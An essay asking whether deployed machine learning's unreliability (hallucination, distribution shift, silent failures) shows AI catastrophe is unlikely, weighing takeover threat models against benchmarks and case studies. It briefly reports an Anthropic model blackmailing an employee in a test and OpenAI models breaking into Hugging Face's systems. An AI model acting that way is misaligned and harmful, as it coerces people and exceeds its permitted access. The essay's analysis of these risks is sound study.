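# Does the unreliability of deployed machine learning show that AI catastrophe is unlikely?

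## The argument from unreliable systems to low risk

Machine learning systems are programs that engineers train on data instead of writing out rule by rule. Companies use them to answer customers, drive taxis, write software and help with tax returns. The best known are large language models, which produce text and can also work as agents, taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to finish a task.

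Some people who build these systems fear that they will lead to catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on the scale of mass deaths. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Gary Marcus (2026) reprinted that estimate to argue against it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

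Many engineers who run machine learning systems for a living also think a catastrophe unlikely, for a reason that comes out of their working day. The models they look after invent facts, stumble on unfamiliar inputs and break without warning. Software like that doesn't look capable of conquering anything. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Deployed systems fail often, and in ways their builders did not expect.
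2. A catastrophe would need long, accurate, coordinated action by AI systems.
3. The failures will persist for the whole of the period in question.
4. So the risk of a catastrophe in that period is low.

Premises 1 and 2 on their own support the modest conclusion that the systems running today are not dangerous in this way. Even someone quite frightened of AI could accept that. The strong conclusion is about systems that will be built in the coming decades, and bug reports from 2026, however many there are, don't support it without premise 3.

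Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is a clear example of inferring low risk from unreliability. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that "today's glitchy AI agents" were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician, and inferred that there was "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. That inference holds only if the glitches go away slowly. The paper did give reasons to expect slow progress, including a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. But fifteen months later, in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), Gus Skorburg, who also thinks an AI takeover is unlikely, described AIs as "rapidly becoming superhuman" in areas such as maths and coding.

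Even a good case for premise 3 gives only limited reassurance. Let p be the chance that the failures persist, and suppose that persistent failures would make a takeover all but impossible. The remaining risk is about (1 − p) × r, where r is the chance of a takeover if systems do become reliable. With invented values of p = 0.7 and r = 0.1, the risk is 3%. A person can therefore be fairly confident that AI will stay unreliable and still estimate a risk that most people would not call low for human extinction.

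### Capability and reliability

Engineers who make this argument usually grant that machine learning systems have quickly become more capable, but they criticize the systems' reliability. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does those things, and how bad its failures are.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time and gets four independent attempts. The chance that at least one works, called pass@4, is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. The chance that all four work, called pass^4, is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Skorburg uses this example, as does Nathan Witkin in *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026), from the newsletter Arachne. Witkin credits Yao and colleagues with the practice of reporting pass^k, the chance that all k attempts work, which they introduced in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of test tasks for customer service agents.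 Pass@4 matters to someone looking for one hole in a server, who can discard failed attempts, while pass^4 matters to someone paying an accountant, who needs the work to be right every time.

The arithmetic assumes that every attempt at every task has the same 80% chance of success. But a model that always solves 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and never solves the other 20 also averages 80%, and its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%.

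Two of the results that Witkin collects show different patterns of failure. On TaxBench, a test built from real clients' tax questions, the top model was right 78% of the time on one attempt and 29% of the time on all five of five attempts, almost exactly what independent attempts would give (0.78⁵ ≈ 0.289). On the banking version of τ-bench, the best model succeeded about 37% of the time on one attempt and about 21% of the time on all four of four attempts, where independent attempts would have given less than 2%. So the model could reliably do perhaps a fifth of the banking tasks, and there was a much larger share that it mostly could not do. Engineers' common complaint that a system works one day and fails the next fits the tax result far better than the banking one.

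### Who makes the argument

Witkin, an essayist who draws on engineering evidence, gives the fullest statement of the argument. He separates the claim that AI is unreliable now from the claim that it will remain so. For the first claim, he cites ten recent benchmarks and a 2026 study by Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that imitates long office projects, the leading model fully succeeded on 3% of tasks. On another benchmark, testers withheld necessary information to see whether models would ask for it. Success rates fell from 75–89% with all the information supplied to 4–24% when some was withheld.

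He then argues that systems unable to do office work will not "string together thousands, or even millions of high-precision, high-stakes executions" to take over the world. This follows only if everything a takeover needs is at least as hard for an AI as office work. That isn't obvious, because the same systems are much better at coding than at running a project.

On persistence Witkin is candid. He writes that nobody can show it "with any real confidence", and offers reasons to lean that way:

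- The computing power behind AI, adjusted for better algorithms, has grown roughly 10,000-fold in four years, and models still do badly on realistic work. Further growth will run into limits of money and electricity.
- Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of training in which a program checks each answer automatically. It works well in maths and coding, and much less well where people disagree about what a good answer is.
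- Businesses keep changing, so a costly training run may be out of date before it pays off.

He gives special weight to the US government's suspension of access to one model, Claude Fable 5, which he expects to make the labs cautious. But a government can lift a suspension, and rules about access do not change how reliable a model is. His other reasons are sensible grounds for expecting slow progress, but none of them gives a timeline. His claim about office jobs extends only to "the foreseeable future", which is much shorter than the coming decades.

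One of his readers raised a different difficulty in the comments, which is that people are unreliable too, and the software industry copes by having other people test and review their work, so perhaps AIs could check the work of other AIs. This would work to the extent that the checkers make different mistakes from the systems they check. If it does work, premise 3 could be false of the combined system even if it is true of every model in it.

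The trend that fits Witkin's argument least well comes from METR, a research non-profit. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Over roughly the year he looks at, this figure rose from about 2 hours to about 12. Witkin had already explained in *Against the METR graph* why he discounts it. METR had about three human timings per task, from engineers it found mainly through its staff's contacts and paid by the hour. When METR's own engineers fixed problems in code they knew, they were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits.

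These faults make the hour figures hard to take literally, but they affect the trend less. If every human timing is too long by the same factor, correcting the error lowers the hour figures but doesn't change the doubling rate. Witkin answers that the error is probably larger for long tasks, which would flatten the curve. That may be so, but the error would have to grow as fast as the task lengths to flatten a sixfold rise completely.

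Skorburg is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Guelph and co-academic director of its centre for responsible AI. He considers several routes to an AI takeover and finds that all of them require the AIs to be "reliable enough to pull it off". His conclusion is narrower than Witkin's. He writes that the gap between capability and reliability protects people "for now" but won't last forever. His opening example shows such a gap closing. Waymo spent over a decade on driverless taxis, starting inside small mapped areas of suburban Phoenix, and by June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Driving is one narrow job, and language-model agents have reached the public by a very different path, but the example still counts against treating a present failure rate as permanent.

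Skorburg also limits what the argument covers. He thinks extinction is very unlikely, but a recoverable catastrophe seems likely to him, either from AI-assisted cyberattacks or from unreliable agents inside weapons and infrastructure. Premise 2 doesn't apply to such a catastrophe, because it doesn't require a long run of accurate action. He worries most that institutions may gradually rebuild their work around AI to make the AI dependable, and then find that they cannot take the work back.

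Bryan Cantrill, who co-founded the server company Oxide, argues from his experience engineering computer hardware, not machine learning. In his 2023 talk *Intelligence is not Enough*, he observed that stories of extinction usually involve an AI inventing a weapon, and asked whether engineering takes only intelligence. He then described getting Oxide's first machine running. The processor would not start properly, although every measurement of its power supply looked excellent. After weeks of near-blind experiments, the team found that a voltage regulator was setting the voltage correctly but, because of a bug, never sending the message to confirm it. Later they found that a network card needed two resets in a row, which the start-up code in older computers had been performing for years.

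The team worked from misleading documents and found fixes that should not have worked. Cantrill credits the team's success to resilience, teamwork and curiosity. He thinks computer programs have none of these, and concludes that AI "cannot engineer autonomously".

Cantrill's stories are good evidence for the part of premise 2 that says building a new weapon would take a long time and bring surprises that no amount of reading could predict. The stories are weaker evidence that the work must be accurate, because Oxide's engineers failed repeatedly and still shipped the machine. They could see each failure and try again. The bugs don't show that programs lack drive. That is a separate belief about software, which Cantrill stated before agents could work for hours at a programming task.

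Working engineers who write about AI in their own names tend to make only part of this argument, or a different one. Glyph Lefkowitz (2026), in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, states premise 1 to criticize bad products. He writes that AIs "cannot reliably provide information", that every chatbot carries a disclaimer admitting this, and that users must always check the output. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, dismisses rogue superintelligence as the main worry and instead fears cheap AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure. In that case the brittleness is in the systems under attack, and it increases the danger. Daniel Lemire (2026), a specialist in software performance, objects in *Fear Is Not an Argument* that the extinction claim is "vague and unfalsifiable", an objection that does not depend on whether AI systems are reliable.

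People closer to machine learning don't all take the same side either. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Ken Archer, who works on Responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, discuss two incidents. In one, an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee in a test. In the other, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Archer and Suhendra attribute both to limits of the technology, arguing that a person would have stopped to ask whether the plan still made sense, while the models carried on. This is the closest anyone inside the industry comes to the engineers' argument. Their explanation also makes that argument less comfortable, because the failure of judgement they describe led OpenAI's models to break into another company's systems.

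Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the reliability study, makes a wider case with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. Nicholas Carlini knows the weaknesses of machine learning models well because he studies how to attack them, but in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* he describes the risks of doom as "just another point on the same spectrum" as nearer harms.

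Marcus relies very little on unreliability in his September 2026 case, although he has long doubted that current methods are enough for general intelligence. He is a cognitive scientist who, according to the Improve the News Foundation, founded a machine learning company that Uber later bought. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. He complains that nobody has explained in a sophisticated way how a superintelligent machine with a motive would go from having that motive to killing everyone, and that the people who predict it underestimate humanity and know nothing about war. He told Julie Jammot of AFP much the same in 2023, saying that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now" because the scenarios were not concrete. He grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. Because his confidence rests on machines' lack of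 motive and on human resilience, he could keep it even if machines became perfectly reliable, whereas Witkin could not.

Critics of premise 3 reply that unreliability is shrinking, perhaps fast enough to disappear within the period that matters. Critics of premise 2 reply that unreliable systems can still do great harm, either by accident or when used by people who need only one of many attempts to succeed.

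## Failure on unfamiliar inputs

A machine learning model can do well in testing and then badly on slightly different data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner, a pandemic changes which patients are in hospital, or a user words a request in an unusual way. This bears on the likelihood of catastrophe because an attempt to take over the world would be a new situation for any AI system, and if AI systems can handle only what they have encountered before, they should fail at it.

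### Why a good test score may not carry over

Training adjusts a model so that its average error is small on examples from some distribution P, meaning a mix of situations that each come up with a certain frequency. The quantity that training pushes down is the expected error on P:

R(P) = Σ P(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, f(x) is the model's answer, and ℓ is the cost of any mistake. In use, the situations come from another distribution, Q, and the expected error is:

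R(Q) = Σ Q(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

A given mistake adds the same loss in both sums, but it is weighted by how often that case occurs, in training for R(P) and in use for R(Q). Suppose that 99% of the training cases are routine and 1% are odd, and that the model gets 1% of the routine cases and half of the odd ones wrong. R(P) is then only about 1.5%. If odd cases make up 40% of what the model meets in use, R(Q) is about 21%. Engineers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data, so the test measures R(P) again and doesn't reveal the higher error rate. Where Q contains situations that P lacks altogether, a low R(P) doesn't guarantee that the model will handle them well.

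The two sums show only that a model isn't guaranteed to do well on new data. It could still do perfectly well, but the argument for low risk depends on it doing badly. Evidence that it will do badly has to come from how real models behave.

Models often fail on unfamiliar inputs because they rely on shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so ignoring them would have raised the model's average error. But a patient whom no doctor has examined yet won't have these marks.

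D'Amour and colleagues mainly study underspecification, where the training data don't determine which of many equally good models to choose. Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people infect others, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Cases initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.25 a day and fit the first weeks equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infectious at once, and the second with about 36%. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, equally good fits gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

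The team found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained one network 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random numbers used to start training. All 50 copies scored very close to 75.9% on the ordinary test. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, and the spread in their scores was about 20 times as large as on the ordinary test. A copy's ordinary score did not predict its score on pixelated photographs. Copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from familiar types of camera but differently on images from a type missing from the training data.

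So engineers are right that a test score doesn't tell them exactly what they are about to deploy. But the random starting point explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions, the 50 copies averaged 25.9%, with a spread of only 0.2 percentage points. They all got worse by nearly the same amount, so the main cause must be something they shared, such as their training photographs.

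### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, is present in about a third of patients who die in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 to build a model that predicts sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

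Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76–83% for the model. AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so random guessing would give 50%. A 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 63%. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

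Part of this drop comes from how sepsis was defined and timed, rather than from distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one.

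A later study of 77,000 patients at Michigan tested how timing affected the model's performance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives an AUC of 87% for scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% for scores made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for scores made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the skin cancer model picked up their ink marks. Epic's training data were full of such signs, but they are absent when a warning would be most useful.

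The results also varied from place to place, with AUCs from 47% to 83% in other outside checks, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When COVID-19 changed the mix of patients, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

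Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUC was 82–92%, against 65–84% for the original. It was still 80–90% when they used only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the shortcut has mostly gone. But local differences remain, since one site had to set its alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases and another had to set it at 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13–26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

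As with Waymo's taxis, the failures became much less common over the years, but this required a new kind of model and separate tuning at each hospital. Someone who has done that work could reasonably doubt that an AI system would make the same adjustments by itself in thousands of unfamiliar places at once.

### Broader training data

The other way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train on so much data that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. Early evidence comes from image recognition. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by following the original recipe as closely as they could. Models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but those that scored best on the old photographs generally scored best on the new ones. John Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found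 that accuracy on old and new data rose together across many other datasets, with some exceptions. So improvements on the familiar test usually carried over to new data, although accuracy there was still lower.

OpenAI's image model CLIP lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Alec Radford and colleagues describe training it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. It matched a standard ImageNet model on the ordinary test without using ImageNet's labelled training examples. It also reduced the gap between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on shifted versions of it by up to 75%.

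A comparison in the underspecification study supports the same conclusion. A model first trained on a far larger image collection scored 52% on ObjectNet, twice the ImageNet-only network's score, although it scored only about ten points higher on the ordinary test. It was also a bigger network, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the extra data. Its copies still differed more from one another on ObjectNet than on the ordinary test.

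These gains may reflect the breadth of CLIP's training data. The internet contains plenty of sketches, blurry snapshots and objects photographed from odd angles, so such pictures are fairly ordinary inputs for CLIP, though they are a distribution shift for a model trained only on ImageNet. If that is the whole explanation, broad training makes fewer inputs unfamiliar but doesn't make a model better at handling the ones that remain unfamiliar.

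### Games without instructions

Language models train on much of what people have put online, so it is hard to find an input that is certainly new to them. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with invented environments. Each is a turn-based game without instructions, so players must experiment to learn the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. Ordinary people can solve all of the games, and the score partly depends on how many actions a player needs.

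When the test came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with hand-built software around it, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, which fits the engineers' view.

The scores then rose quickly. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% on an adapted setup, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older material. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

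ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems can't handle unfamiliar situations. The model's notes record the objects in a game, the rules for how they interact and a plan of action, in its own compact shorthand. It did not need to have met the game before, because it could experiment, work out the rules and act on them. The classifiers in the ImageNet studies had one look at each picture and no chance to investigate, so we can infer little from the penalty in those studies about a system that can do this.

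The gap between setups partly supports the engineers' view. With the same games and the same model, a change in the surrounding software moves the score by 30 points. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score also ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning its operators allowed, and it did better with none than with a little. On the adapted setup, its score never fell below 96.7%. People who build products on these models constantly see this kind of variation, which helps explain why their experience can be so much worse than the headline scores suggest.

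A low score under the standard setup is weaker evidence about what the models could do in a catastrophe, because that setup discards most of a model's reasoning between moves and an operator can choose to keep it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes doing that in July. An engineer with a badly configured system sees real failures, but a capable attacker, or an AI company running its own best model, would have good reason to fix the configuration.

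Good supporting software can also make up for a smaller model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system on an open-source language model that ran offline on one graphics card. The system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, and it scored 75.56% on the test's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Many other current models still do very badly. In ARC Prize's results table, Inkling 2 Small, a model from November 2026, has 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so its skill with one kind of novelty hardly carried over to another.

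### Where the edge is now

Broader training has greatly expanded the range of inputs that models can handle, but there is no good reason to think that range is now unlimited. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's competition, argued that the reasoning of frontier models was limited by what their knowledge covered. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 could mean that this is no longer true, or that developers trained their models on many similar games, which made a new one less unfamiliar. Outsiders can't easily tell which. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the model looked pretty impressive, but complained that little was known about how it works. He considers the robustness of the new skill the key question, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

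ARC Prize concedes part of this. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real environments are less predictable. Carmakers and hospitals deal with that by restricting where a system may operate and testing it there, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is valid only for stated operating conditions. Unexpected conditions can still arise within a restricted area. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) cites the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street at dead traffic lights.

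An AI system attempting a takeover would have no tested operating area to stay inside. Parts of the attempt would still resemble the ARC-AGI-3 games. An agent breaking into a computer, for example, often finds out within seconds whether a move worked, and can try another. Winning a war or keeping control of a country gives slow, ambiguous feedback and few second chances. The engineers' case is much stronger there, since ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything like it. But the best models no longer fail merely because a situation is new, so the engineers would have to argue that models can't learn under those conditions.

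## Hallucination and silent failures

An agent can learn an unfamiliar game because the game signals which moves fail, but many errors in deployed machine learning produce no such signal. A language model can hallucinate, stating a falsehood as fluently as a fact. A production system can also fail silently, getting steadily worse while its servers run normally and no alarm goes off. Both problems seem to support the claim that AI systems couldn't act accurately for as long as a takeover would require, because an error is hard to correct when nobody has noticed it.

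### How training leads to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Models learn some falsehoods from the internet, but Kalai and his co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every statement in the training data were true. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text.

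They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the chance that a statement it generates belongs to E. They then set up a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half the statements in this task are true ones from the training distribution, half are false ones drawn at random from E, and the job is to sort them. Any language model can do this sorting. It accepts a statement if its own probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and it rejects the rest. If err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, then:

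err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats accepting a false statement separately from rejecting a true one. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, while the statement turns up in the sorting task with probability 1/(2|E|). That statement therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose the true statements that a model rejects make up 20% of real text. If the model is well calibrated, about 20% of the statements it generates will fall below its threshold. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of that 20% consists of false statements.

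The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated in this sense. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with their share of real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave those statements too much or too little probability could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities.

A calibrated model can't generate true statements more reliably than it can recognise them. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to recognise misspellings and rarely makes them. But it does about as well as chance at telling whether a date is a stranger's birthday, because there is no pattern to learn. Its classification error, err_iiv, is then near one half, and the lower bound on its generation error, err, is near 1.

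### Facts that appear once

To estimate how many facts are like the stranger's birthday, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, which estimates how much remains unseen from the things seen exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds in a forest, and 200 of them are from species that appear only once in her notes, then about a fifth of the next birds she sees will probably be from species that are new to her.

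The same reasoning applies to training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples that appear once, N is the number of examples, and |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. With 100 million examples and δ = 0, the corrections subtract about 2 percentage points and leave a bound of 18%. With one million examples, they subtract about 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker.

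The theory explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear often in the training data. It does less well at explaining why models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which also appear many times online. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, suggests that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Letter counting is a similar case. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model can fix this kind of error, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday that isn't in its data.

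Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion, sometimes drawn from results like these, that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound covers pretrained models that fill in a date about as often as the text they learned from. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers can also teach a model to decline to answer during the training that follows pretraining. So the theorem does not establish that the failures will persist. Anyone using it to argue that they will must explain why developers would fail to teach models to decline.

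### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the industry scores models encourages them to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero.

A penalty of L points for each wrong answer changes this. A guess is then worth p − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). If the model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess is worth 0.3 points without a penalty, −0.4 with a penalty of one point, and −1.8 with a penalty of three points, so declining is better under either penalty.

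OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two real models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row applies a one-point penalty to the same results.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with one point off per error | −51 | −4 |

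o4-mini ranks slightly higher on an ordinary leaderboard, despite making almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They also ran an experiment with four frontier models from late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and compared its answers, giving the first if they agreed and declining to answer if they disagreed. This check reduced errors in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, dropped from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score.

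Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour even without the check. With one point off per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty. But the adjustment was too small. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject a useful fix. It doesn't show how much of current models' hallucination comes from that incentive, since developers also see complaints from customers and can measure errors themselves. But if incentives are a large part of the problem, a developer that trains against guessing should be able to reduce hallucination a great deal.

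### How often current models hallucinate

At least one developer seems to have done so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a test that originally had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model with a high rate usually guesses when it lacks the answer.

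When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it by answering more questions correctly, but had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The new version is harder because it leaves out questions that most models could already answer.

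The published scores and rates are enough to work out roughly how often each model was right, wrong or neither:

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
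| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Newer models clearly make fewer errors than those of late 2025, but only some developers' models also abstain more. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but it declines most of the questions it can't answer, so it makes less than a quarter as many errors. Anthropic's models improved mainly by answering more questions correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, its rates of right and wrong answers were each about two points higher than Fable 5's, so the net score was unchanged.

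A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer most questions. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. By November a much bigger model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 4%, but its net score implies that it answered no more than half the questions correctly. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks older open models about concepts that don't exist, found the same trade-off. The models that most often declined to explain an invented concept also tended to decline questions about real ones. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So they often had the information they needed to avoid the error but didn't use it unless the question prompted them to.

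Benchmarks of this kind measure recall under fixed conditions, and products in daily use can do better or worse. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, covers a test of seven chatbots before the midterm elections, commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

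Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had found similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. Whatever the right figure is for each product, voting rules are a hard case for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give. The rules vary by place and change between elections, and the correct version may appear on only a few web pages. A voter given a wrong deadline also can't detect the mistake from the answer itself.

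### Systems that get worse without an error message

Ordinary software often stops and reports an error when something goes wrong, such as when a program tries to open a file that doesn't exist. But a machine learning model will turn almost any numbers into an answer. If a hospital's database team changes a weight field from pounds to kilograms, a model that reads the field will treat adult patients as if they weighed as little as children, and will keep returning risk scores in the correct format.

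Engineers at Google described this problem years before chatbots became popular. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues explained that the model is a small part of a real machine learning system, and that most of the code around it collects, converts and checks data. They summed up the difficulty as "changing anything changes everything". A model learns to use its inputs together, so changing one can alter how much each of the others should count. If a model has learned to compensate for an input that always reads too high, it will start making errors when another team fixes that input.

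Sculley and colleagues also described feedback loops, in which a model influences the data it later learns from. A shop's recommendation system, for example, learns from what customers click, but customers can click only on what it shows them. Two systems can also affect each other without any direct connection. If one chooses which products appear on a page and another chooses the reviews beside them, an improvement to either will change how customers respond to the other. Neither system crashes, and each team may see only an unexplained shift in its own figures.

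Distribution shift can do the same while the software stays unchanged, as the sepsis model showed during the pandemic.

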